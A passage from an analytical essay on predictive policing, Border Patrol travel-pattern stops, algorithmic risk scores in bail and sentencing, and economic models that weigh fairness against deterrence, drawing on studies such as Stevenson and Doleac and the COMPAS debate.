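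The direction of the bias was also unexpected. When the methods used all types of crime, the share of police going to white neighbourhoods rose over time in most settings. PredPol sent mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton more police than their share of crime warranted. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, police shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. Regardless of the trend, Black neighbourhoods received more police on average in most of the simulations. A department's choice of which crimes to forecast may therefore affect which residents see more police.

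The simulation treats Baltimore's records as a complete list of its crimes. If the police overlooked crime in white neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulated police could not find it either. The simulation also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which rules out the problem that Akpinar and co-authors found in Bogotá. As in the urn model, patrols never prevent crime. The simulation measures accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detect, so a method could score perfectly even if policing deterred nobody.

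The fairness measures have a similar weakness, because they count officers but do not measure what the officers do. Residents may welcome an extra patrol car if its driver chats to shopkeepers, but find it a burden if the driver searches teenagers. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that police presence tends to reassure white communities and frighten Black ones. A city could assign police to every neighbourhood in exact proportion to its crime and still treat some neighbourhoods much worse than others.

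### A favourable trial and a program that was nearly always wrong

The best evidence that forecasts can reduce crime comes from trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, which Mohler and colleagues published in 2015 as *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. A forecasting program and the police's own crime analysts each chose squares on a map to patrol. The program's squares captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'. In Los Angeles, officers used one of the two maps, chosen at random each day. Patrols in the program's squares reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols in the analysts' squares had no significant effect.

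Mohler and his co-author Jeffrey Brantingham had founded PredPol, the company that sold the program, and five of the study's seven authors are the named inventors on a patent for predictive policing. Choosing the map at random guards against some of the ways this financial interest could influence the result, because nobody could save the easiest days for the program. But the researchers still had to decide how to relate crime to the time officers spent in the squares. A replication by researchers with nothing to sell would be more convincing.

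Brantingham, Mohler and Matthew Valasik later used the Los Angeles trial to check for racial bias. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when officers used the program's map and days when they used the analysts'. This is some reassurance that the program was no worse than the analysts. But the result would be the same if both maps had sent officers to neighbourhoods that the police had always watched too closely. Semsar and colleagues point out that the comparison also doesn't cover what happens after the program has learned from its own patrols for a long time.

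The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found much worse results in Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 its reporters Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu checked 23,631 of the program's 2018 predictions for the city. Each one named a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than half a percent, matched a crime that somebody later reported.

Any forecast for so small an area and so short a time will nearly always be wrong, so the program's accuracy should be compared with that of random choice or a sergeant's guess. In a town with 700 squares and two burglaries per shift, a square picked at random would be right about 0.3 percent of the time. A police chief in Plainfield couldn't blame the wrong predictions on patrols scaring burglars away, because a police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the program, if at all. The city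 had paid more than $20,000 for the first year.

The two results are compatible because a program can be twice as good as an analyst and still be wrong about a particular square more than 99 times in 100. How much this matters depends on what the police do with the forecast. If a patrol car has to be somewhere, it may as well be where crime is slightly more likely. But an officer who stops a pedestrian for walking through a predicted square is relying on a chance of under 1 percent that any crime will happen there, and a far smaller chance that this person will commit it.

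Neither the trial nor The Markup's check measured how patrols in the predicted squares treated residents. The trial counted crimes and patrol time, and the later study of bias counted arrests. A resident whom officers stopped, questioned for ten minutes and let go would not appear in any of these figures.

### Chicago's list of people

In 2013, Chicago's police began using the Strategic Subject List to try to prevent shootings. The list ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Its first version used arrest records, particularly whom people had been arrested with, to trace their social networks, so arrests served as a proxy for the company people kept as well as for crime.

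Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND evaluated that version in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared 426 people at the top of the list with similar people who were not on it. People on the list were no less likely to be killed or shot, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. The researchers suggested that detectives had used the list to find suspects after shootings. The police had given commanders little guidance on what else to do with the names.

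During the first year, 405 people were killed in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. The risk for people on the list was nearly 50 times the city average, so as a prediction the list was a considerable achievement. But even if the police had protected everyone on it, they would have saved only three of the 405 victims.

Combining victims and offenders in one ranking made the harm worse. Someone who ranks high because their friends keep getting shot needs protection, and perhaps help to move away. An officer who sees that person's name on a list of likely gunmen may search them instead. The programme began as a way to keep people alive, but the police had no measure of whether it did, while arrests were easy to count.

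Later, much larger versions scored about 400,000 people from 0 to 500, using factors such as age, past arrests and whether someone had been shot before. An arrest could raise a person's score even without a conviction. A high score could attract more police attention, which made another arrest more likely. The rules of the Los Angeles scheme created the same loop by adding a point for every police contact.

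Chicago stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general published a review that criticized their reliability, the training of the officers who used them, and the effect of counting arrests that had not led to convictions. Nobody had tracked the harm to innocent people with high scores, such as the number of extra stops or visits from detectives.

### Drivers with unusual journeys

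*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a US Border Patrol programme that began about ten years earlier near the borders and now extends far into the country. The Associated Press investigation drew on thousands of pages of records and interviews with eight former officials.

Cameras photograph passing number plates, and software uses the photographs to work out where each vehicle has been. An algorithm flags journeys that look abnormal, such as a quick trip to the border region and back or a route that avoids a checkpoint. An agent then looks at the flagged vehicle and may ask local police to stop it. The officer finds a traffic violation to give as the official reason, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they hide the tip that prompted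 them.

According to its parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, the programme helps to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. The software treats unusual journeys as a sign of smuggling, but people also make them because they have a sick relative, have a new job or dislike motorways. Smugglers are rare, so most of the drivers the software flags may be innocent, as were most of the people the benefits agency fined.

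In 2022 Alek Schott, who lives in Houston, drove to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight in a hotel, and met a colleague there before a business meeting. The Border Patrol knew all this and asked sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, to stop his car on the way home. The deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched the car thoroughly, and found nothing. Joel Babb, the deputy who made the stop, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

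In February 2025, a Texas police officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico, and the Border Patrol had requested the stop. A search found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash from customers, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never brought charges and eventually gave up trying to seize the money and the vehicle. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers, a cost of the search that the police did not have to pay.

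Even the programme's hit rate is uncertain. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85 percent of stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another part of the Border Patrol did not know of any successful stop based on travel patterns alone. If Babb's remark is accurate for his county, deputies search nine innocent drivers for every offender they find. These are recollections and offhand remarks, and nobody has published the numbers of stops and finds needed to calculate the rate.

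In *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, Cox (2026) reports for 404 Media that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's finances. One team examined the finances of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana one night in May, and passed its findings to the state's highway patrol. An officer stopped Olson and gave a partly obstructed number plate as the reason. Olson, who works on a licensed cannabis farm in California, had marijuana and hash oil in the car. The authorities charged him with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

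The agent had noted financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", and the police found drugs, so the stop was a success by the programme's own measure. We can't tell from one find how many other people have similar finances and no drugs. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, the agent had also looked at Olson's earlier arrests, so it is unclear how much the financial data added. Customs and Border Protection would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. Cox found teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, and the agency declined to say whether there are more.

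Secrecy makes it difficult for such a programme to deter anyone. The Border Patrol has disguised cameras as traffic barrels and, according to former officials, has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them. Cameras can't deter smugglers who don't know about them. Smugglers who keep losing loads may eventually guess that they are being watched, but they will learn it from the seizures, much as fare evaders learn about plain-clothes inspectors by getting caught. Sheriff Mark Dannels of Cochise County, Arizona, told the Associated Press that cooperation with the Border Patrol lets his deputies put some "deterrence" behind the message "Don't come here". A visible checkpoint would convey that message more clearly.

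The agency tried to block the release of Texas records, arguing that they would help people avoid detection. That justifies hiding where a particular camera is, just as it justifies hiding a city's patrol routes, but it doesn't justify hiding how many drivers the police have searched without finding anything.

The programme's records also make its mistakes hard to trace. Babb testified that he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which indicates that another agency sent a tip but not what the tip was. An analyst would have trouble using such reports to find out which travel patterns had led to useless searches.

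Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation had never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott had told the Associated Press that for every driver who challenges a stop, there are probably a thousand who lack the time or money to do so. That figure is a guess, but neither the Border Patrol nor the police have published a better one. The time and freedom those drivers lose do not count against the programme's success.

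## What happens when risk scores inform bail and sentencing?

American judges often see a risk assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial and, after a conviction, whether to impose a prison sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used such scores at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did. The scores are attractive because a court that knew who would reoffend could prevent the same amount of crime with fewer prison cells and spare many people a sentence that protects nobody.

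### How a score is built

Most scores are checklists. Researchers take the records of past offenders, work out which facts correlated with reoffending, and give each fact points. To build Virginia's score for nonviolent offenders, the state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 people to find traits that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. Its checklist covered the type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only nine.

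More complicated formulas don't seem to help much. In one comparison that Stevenson and Doleac cite, a rule based only on age and previously missed court dates predicted future missed court dates almost as well as machine-learning models with 64 inputs.

Most scores predict rearrest or reconviction because those are the outcomes that police and court records contain. Both are proxies for reoffending, and both depend on where police look, as do the records behind patrol forecasts. A high score at a bail hearing is also not evidence that the defendant committed the offence.

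### Risk and responsiveness

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a judge also needs to know what difference intervening would make. Some defendants will stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, and some will be rearrested either way. Bail prevents an offence only if the defendant would offend without it but not with it. It may also cause offences by people who otherwise wouldn't offend, perhaps because they can't pay, stay in jail and lose their jobs.

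Suppose 100 defendants each have a 50 percent chance of rearrest without bail and a 48 percent chance with it. For another 100 defendants, the chances are 20 percent and 10 percent. A judge who follows the risk score will set bail for the first group and prevent two rearrests, but setting it for the second group would have prevented ten. Police make the same mistake when they search the group with the highest hit rate instead of the group in which searches would deter the most crime.

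A risk score is more useful for incapacitation than for deterrence, because locking up the people most likely to offend prevents the most crime whether or not they respond to threats.

Becker's theory of deterrence applies to only part of what risk scores do. Cash bail is a threat because a defendant who pays it and then misses court can lose the money. Sentencing by score also changes the expected sanction for people who have not yet offended. If a state stops imprisoning thieves with low scores, an employed, married 45-year-old with no record has less to fear from stealing. Stevenson and Doleac measured reoffending by people already convicted, so their figures would not measure any new stealing by people with no record.

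Becker's formula gives no reason to sentence a 20-year-old to more time than a 45-year-old for the same theft just because the 20-year-old is more likely to steal again. A court would do that to incapacitate the 20-year-old, and it would use a risk score to prevent as much crime as possible with a limited number of cells.

### Virginia's quota

Virginia adopted its risk score because it expected to run out of prison cells. In 1994 the state abolished parole, required prisoners to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free beds for them, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison. The Code of Virginia's *Powers and duties* directed the sentencing commission to determine whether this was feasible "with due regard for public safety needs".

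The commission set the cutoff score to separate the lowest-risk 25 percent of offenders from the rest. The state's need for prison beds therefore determined how many people to spare. Nobody had decided that a quarter of thieves deserved less than prison, or that a particular chance of reoffending was low enough to accept. If the state had needed twice as many beds, the same method would have classed half the offenders as low-risk.

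The plan was designed to be lenient. It covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommended jail or prison. Those who scored below a cutoff also received a recommendation for a milder sentence, such as probation. For everyone else, the formal recommendation stayed the same. A negative retributivist could accept this as long as the original sentences were no more than the offenders deserved.

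The National Center for State Courts evaluated a pilot of the risk score and, in *Risk Assessment*, called it effective for picking good candidates for diversion. When the commission tested a revised version on past offenders, 12 percent of those below the cutoff had reoffended, compared with 38 percent of those above it. Evaluators expected the score to save the state about $4 million if every court used it. Virginia introduced it statewide in July 2002.

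### What judges did with the score

Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether judges paid attention to the score by comparing offenders just below the cutoff with offenders just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentences, although judges followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it appeared. In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered the score, and one likened using it to going to a psychic.

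Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after 2002 for offenders who were eligible for a risk score and for those who weren't. Total imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges became more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones, and the two changes cancelled out. The form had a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and judges apparently treated an empty box as a warning, which the commission had not intended.

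The opposite happened with a separate score for sex offenders, which the state had designed to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. After it was introduced, sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter on average. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a way to defend a lenient sentence if the offender committed another crime. Judges may lose their jobs if they release someone who reoffends, but they will probably never hear about it if they imprison somebody harmless. The score may have partly corrected for this imbalance.

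Risk scores could have reduced crime without changing the number of people in prison, by shifting prison time toward those most likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell. In their main estimate, the share of nonviolent offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. They found that prison reduced reoffending by high-risk offenders for up to seven years, which is evidence against the explanation that prison made them worse. A likelier explanation is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even a new score they built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Such a score can still separate a group in which 12 percent reoffend from one in which 38 percent do, but most people in the riskier group will not reoffend.

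Virginia still uses a version of the score. In the year to June 2025, nearly half of the offenders assessed were recommended for an alternative to the guideline sentence, and judges followed about half of those recommendations. About a third of the alternative sentences included a jail term of less than a year in place of prison.

### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

Judges systematically departed from the score in favor of younger offenders. Among offenders with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to those under 23. Age was one of the checklist's best predictors of reoffending, so this leniency partly offset the effect of age on the score.

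Courts have long treated youth as grounds for leniency because young people are more impulsive and easier to lead, and so less to blame for what they do. On this view, if a 19-year-old and a 40-year-old each steal a car, the 19-year-old deserves the milder sentence. But the 19-year-old gets the higher risk score, because young people reoffend more. Better data would not remove this conflict, because a more accurate score would still count youth against the 19-year-old.

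A person whose car was stolen by a 19-year-old may reply that the thief's immaturity doesn't reduce the loss, and that the state should use its limited prison space to prevent as many thefts as possible. This is a serious argument for a short sentence but a weaker one for a long sentence, because many young offenders grow out of crime. A score that predicts reoffending over the next three years gives little reason to hold a 19-year-old until age 30.

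The score made sentences harsher for the young, despite the judges' leniency. After its adoption, the chance of jail or prison for offenders under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and their relative sentence length rose by about 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap in imprisonment would have widened by 15 percentage points, and young people's sentences would have grown by roughly half relative to older people's. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict obedience would also have reduced imprisonment overall.

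Race was not on the checklist, but white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cutoff than Black offenders with the same guideline sentence. The gap came mainly from differences in earlier imprisonment, employment, gender and marital status. When the state revised the score in 2013, it dropped items such as employment and marital status, which do not measure criminal conduct.

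Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black offenders' sentences. Judges already sentenced Black offenders more harshly before the score was introduced. In the courts that relied on the score most, Black offenders' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white offenders', partly because judges more often overlooked a high score when the offender was white.

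### The case for prediction

Judges who ignore a score still have to predict what a defendant will do, and may do it badly. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City bail cases to estimate what would happen if a program chose whom to jail before trial. They used "crime" mainly to mean missing a court date, the risk that New York law told bail judges to consider. They estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or that the number of people in jail could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime.

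Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers relied on New York's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program pick the riskiest of them to jail, until the share still free matched that of a stricter judge. They could then see whether the program or the stricter judge had chosen better.

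*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the riskiest of the remaining defendants. Even a program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that the judges were often reacting to vivid but uninformative details of a case.

These estimates depend on judges having comparable cases. The largest figures also require a guess about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, and they assume that nobody overrules the program. They also treat releasing a risky defendant as a mistake by the judge. Stevenson and Doleac object that the judge may have known the risk and released a teenager anyway, out of mercy. If so, the simulations count that choice as an error and overstate what a program could achieve.

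This objection has less force for bail than for sentencing, at least in law. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic states where bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. The judges saw a score and often overrode it. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than an algorithm that released the same number of people, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

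The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the algorithm had no data on. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Following a risk score would have prevented those additional detentions.

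A later study of New York reaches a more cautious conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Most of the judges may still predict reasonably well.

### Trials with real judges

The best way to test a risk score's effect is to show it to judges in some cases and not in others. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The score is based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record, and a local formula turns it into a bail recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who set bail saw the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

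*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the officials moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent avoided cash bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the official did not. But 28 percent of all defendants whose scores were shown were accused of new crimes before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent of those whose scores were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the score also made no measurable difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

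Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. The score may not have distinguished risky defendants from safe ones very well in that county, and bail itself may have deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. Bail burdened the other 95 percent without changing their behaviour, and no score could have made it an effective threat to them.

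*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data from the same trial to compare the judges' accuracy with that of the score. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or requires no bail from someone who then offends or misses court. Seeing the score did not make judges more accurate. Following it in every case would have made decisions worse, mainly because it recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judges set it.

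The Dane County findings seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues because the comparisons were different. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, while the Dane County comparison included the cutoff that local officials had chosen for recommending bail. A program can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make worse decisions if someone sets its cutoff too low.

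The best cutoff depends on how bad an unnecessary bail is compared with an offence that bail might have prevented. Suppose a stricter rule avoids 5 wrongful releases in every 100 cases but imposes 20 more unnecessary bails. The rule does more good than harm only if an unnecessary bail is less than a quarter as bad as a wrongful release. Ben-Michael and colleagues don't choose a value for this ratio, because no one can determine it from the data. A county that buys a score with a preset cutoff accepts someone else's choice of ratio.

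In Utah, the judges were harsher than the score. Imai and colleagues describe a trial of the same score covering 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges who did not see the score set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases, compared with 46.1 percent for judges who saw it. So the score can make strict judges more lenient, though most of the disagreement remained.

### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

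COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it uses more than 130 variables that its owner does not disclose, but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience with the task.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS risk scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated a higher risk. COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both were largely right about the numbers but used different standards of fairness, and an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when one group has a higher rate of rearrest.

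The table shows why, for two imaginary groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 400 | 200 |
| People with a high score | 600 | 200 |
| Share of high scorers rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low scorers rearrested | 10% | 10% |
| People with a high score but no rearrest | 240 | 80 |
| Share of people with no rearrest who had a high score | 40% | 10% |

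The score is calibrated, which means that defendants with the same score are equally likely to be rearrested whichever group they belong to. For a high score, that chance is 60 percent in both groups. But among defendants who will not be rearrested, the share who get a high score, called the false positive rate, is four times as high in group A as in group B.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *r* be the share of a group who are rearrested, *v* the share of high scorers who are rearrested, and *m* the share of rearrested people who had low scores. The false positive rate is then

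*r*/(1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the group with the larger *r* must have the higher false positive rate. In the table, *m* also differs, at 10 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, which widens the gap. A county could equalize the false positive rates by giving group A a higher cutoff, but a high score would then mean a greater risk in group A than in group B. In general, the conflict would disappear only if both groups had the same rearrest rate or the predictions were perfect.

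Calibration is the better standard for a judge estimating how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, while the false positive rate matters more to an innocent or reformed person who wants to know how likely the system is to treat them as dangerous. Neither standard corrects for uneven policing. If police patrol group A more heavily, some of its extra 200 rearrests may reflect the patrols rather than any difference in behaviour, but the score will still look calibrated.

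### What Eric Loomis could challenge

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, that his scores were based on what similar people had done, and that the formula used his gender.

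In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check the facts behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and could offer other evidence that the score was wrong. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies had raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders.

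Under this ruling, a defendant can correct a mistaken conviction on the record but can't find out how much it added to the score. A judge who reads the warnings doesn't learn how far to discount the score either. According to Stevenson and Doleac, courts have since done little to restrict secret scores.

Virginia's checklist is much easier to challenge because a defendant can see every item and its points, but that doesn't make the points fair. A 22-year-old can see from the form that being young counted for more than five jail stays would have, but can only ask the judge for leniency.

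### Language models

A language model can read material that a checklist leaves out, such as an officer's account of the arrest, so it might detect some of what the best judges notice. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model on the Dane County cases, they found that replacing the judge with it would have made bail decisions less accurate.

In a second test, on sentencing, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) examines whether a language model's general knowledge about crime helps it predict which defendants will reoffend. The researchers gave it the ordinary facts about each case and added its predictions to a standard statistical model that already used those facts. Adding the predictions did not help the statistical model explain who reoffended.

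Newer models may be better at reading long case files, but they can't recover information the files don't contain. Whether someone reoffends depends partly on whether they find a job, whom they meet and whether police catch them, and most of that happens after the judge decides.

A court with a backlog might still want a model that only equalled its judges, because it would be faster and cheaper. Utah's first bail decisions would be easy to hand over to a model, because the judge already decides from the papers alone, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. A model built to predict rearrest could process the same papers in seconds. But it would also count youth against a defendant, as Virginia's checklist does, and no judge would be there to disagree.

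## How could an objective be written so that these values survive?

A planner who looks for the cheapest deterrence must be told to consider proportionality and the protection of innocent people, just as a program that replaced a judge would be lenient to young defendants only if somebody had built that leniency into it. The planner can give each value a price, so that it counts alongside money. A legislature can instead impose the value as a constraint, or rank it above cost, so that cost matters only when two policies respect the value equally well.

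### Giving fairness a price

In the full version of their numerical example, in which an offence does $1,000 of harm and everyone owns $10,000, Polinsky and Shavell add a term *v*(*f*) to social welfare for the satisfaction or distress that everyone together feels when an offender receives the sanction *f*. In the example,

*v*(*f*) = −0.0001(*f* − 1,500)²

This public thinks $1,500 is the fair sanction and feels no distress when an offender pays it. A $10,000 sanction causes distress worth $7,225. An offender who escapes sanction causes distress worth $225, because people also dislike seeing offences go unpunished.

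Suppose first that the government cannot change the probability of detection, which is 15 percent. If it ignores fairness, it will set the sanction at $6,667, because 15 percent of that is $1,000, the harm from the offence. Once *v* counts, the best sanction is $3,946, a compromise between fairness and deterrence. Many people will still offend, and a sanction closer to $1,500 would be fairer to them. But deterrence now justifies a higher sanction than before, because the public's distress adds to the damage from each offence. At a sanction of $3,946, this distress averages $281 per offence, which raises the damage to $1,281. With that much damage, a government concerned only with deterrence would set the sanction at $8,540.

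If the government can choose both the sanction and the probability of detection, the results are as follows.

| | Fairness ignored | Fairness priced |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | $10,000 | $3,827 |
| Probability of detection | 8% | 17% |
| Enforcement spending per head | $80 | $170 |
| Expected sanction | $800 | $651 |
| Share of people who offend | 60% | 67% |

The government spends twice as much and deters fewer people. Another percentage point of detection still costs $10 per head, but it now adds $38 to the expected sanction instead of $100.

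The fairness term also lowers the value of the standard policy, a $10,000 sanction with 8 percent detection. Without the term, the policy is worth $160 per head. After subtracting the public's distress, it is a loss of $311 per head. Having no enforcement would be a loss of $225, so people with these feelings would prefer no enforcement to the standard policy.

This method has the same weakness as Robinson and Darley's theory, because it relies on how people feel about a sanction and not on whether the sanction is fair. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that *v* would include spiteful pleasure. Suppose the public thought $5,000 was the fair sanction and nothing else in the example changed. Each unpunished offender would then cause $2,500 of distress, and the best policy would be a $10,000 sanction with 20 percent detection, which would deter everyone. A more vindictive public would thus make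 the maximal sanction the best policy again. Nobody in the example would have to pay it, but in a real town some people would offend anyway. The term also grows with the number of people who care, so an offence on the national news could justify a different sanction from an identical offence that nobody heard about.

Polinsky and Shavell defend their use of preferences by arguing that a policy based on principles of fairness that nobody cares about can leave every person worse off. If every driver would rather face a tiny risk of a huge fine than pay taxes for more parking attendants, a city that refuses to set such fines on principle leaves all of them with a system they like less. This argument is good when everyone faces the same risk, but much weaker when a majority sets the sanctions for offences that mostly a minority commits, because the majority then benefits from severe sanctions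 that fall mostly on others.

In a footnote, Polinsky and Shavell allow that *v* could instead stand for an external measure of fairness. This would protect unpopular offenders, because a philosopher's view of what offenders deserve would replace the public's. But fairness would still be weighed against savings, and a large enough saving could outweigh it whatever the value of *v*. If catching offenders cost twice as much, the best sanction in the example would rise from $3,827 to about $4,500, although the offence would be no worse.

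A planner can also put a price on punishing innocent people. Nurhan and Short (2026), in *Modelling crime response to deterrence*, let a judge choose how strong the evidence for a conviction must be and a legislator choose the sanction. Together they minimize

crime rate + *λf*ⁿ*w*

where *w* is the share of the population who are innocent and punished. The number *λ* sets how much their punishment matters compared with crime, and *n* sets how quickly the harm to them grows with the sanction.

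Setting *n* = 1, which counts the total punishment that innocent people receive, puts no limit on severity. The legislator can keep raising the sanction while the judge demands stronger and stronger evidence, until convictions of innocent people become so rare that their total punishment is close to zero. To prevent this, the harm counted has to grow much faster than the sanction. In Nurhan and Short's worked example, *n* must be greater than 5. They use 6, so doubling a sanction makes the harm to an innocent person count 64 times as much.

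With that weight on injustice, the best policy in the example convicts 2 percent of innocent people, and 20 percent of the population commit crimes. If the judge cared only about crime and the sanction stayed the same, the crime rate would fall to 19 percent, but the court would convict 18 percent of innocent people. Nurhan and Short chose these numbers for illustration, but the example shows how much injustice a policy can cause for a small reduction in crime when the objective gives injustice no weight.

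### Imposing a limit, and what it costs

Suppose a legislature decides that nobody who commits the $1,000 offence deserves a sanction above $1,500, and adds this cap to the standard model without the fairness term. The planner will then end enforcement. The first dollar per head spent on detection raises the expected sanction by $1.50, and each dollar of expected sanction is worth at most 50 cents, so the spending yields at most 75 cents of benefit. Any cap below $2,000 has the same effect. A cap of $4,000 leaves some enforcement in place, but the best expected sanction falls from $800 to $500.

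The legislature meant to protect offenders from excessive fines, but it left victims unprotected. To avoid this, it has to set a minimum expected sanction, such as $800, which is enough to deter 40 percent of people from offending. The table shows what this costs under each cap.

| Cap on the sanction | Probability of detection needed | Spending per head | Price of proportionality | Spending per offence prevented |
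|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8% | $80 | none | $200 |
| $4,000 | 20% | $200 | $120 | $500 |
| $1,500 | 53% | $533 | $453 | $1,333 |

In a town of 100,000 people, the $4,000 cap would cost $12 million and the $1,500 cap $45 million. Under the lower cap, preventing an offence costs more than the harm it does, and the $480 per head that the town collects in fines no longer covers the cost of enforcement. Taxpayers could reasonably ask the legislature to raise the cap, which would burden offenders, or lower the floor, which would burden victims.

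The calculation can also show where a strict cap is expensive. Raising the cap from $1,500 to $1,600 would save $33 per person, while raising it from $4,000 to $4,100 would save only $5. Judgments about what people deserve are too imprecise to separate $1,500 from $1,600, so a legislature has good reason to set a low cap at the upper end of the range it finds defensible, though it can't determine that range from the calculation.

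Constraints have weaknesses too. A planner who must keep the expected sanction at $800 will set the sanction at the cap, because a lower sanction would mean paying to catch more offenders. Everyone caught then pays the amount meant as the most anyone could deserve, even a first offender who would have stopped after a warning. Constraints can also be impossible to meet together: with a cap of $500, even catching every offender would not produce an expected sanction of $800.

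### Letting cost break ties

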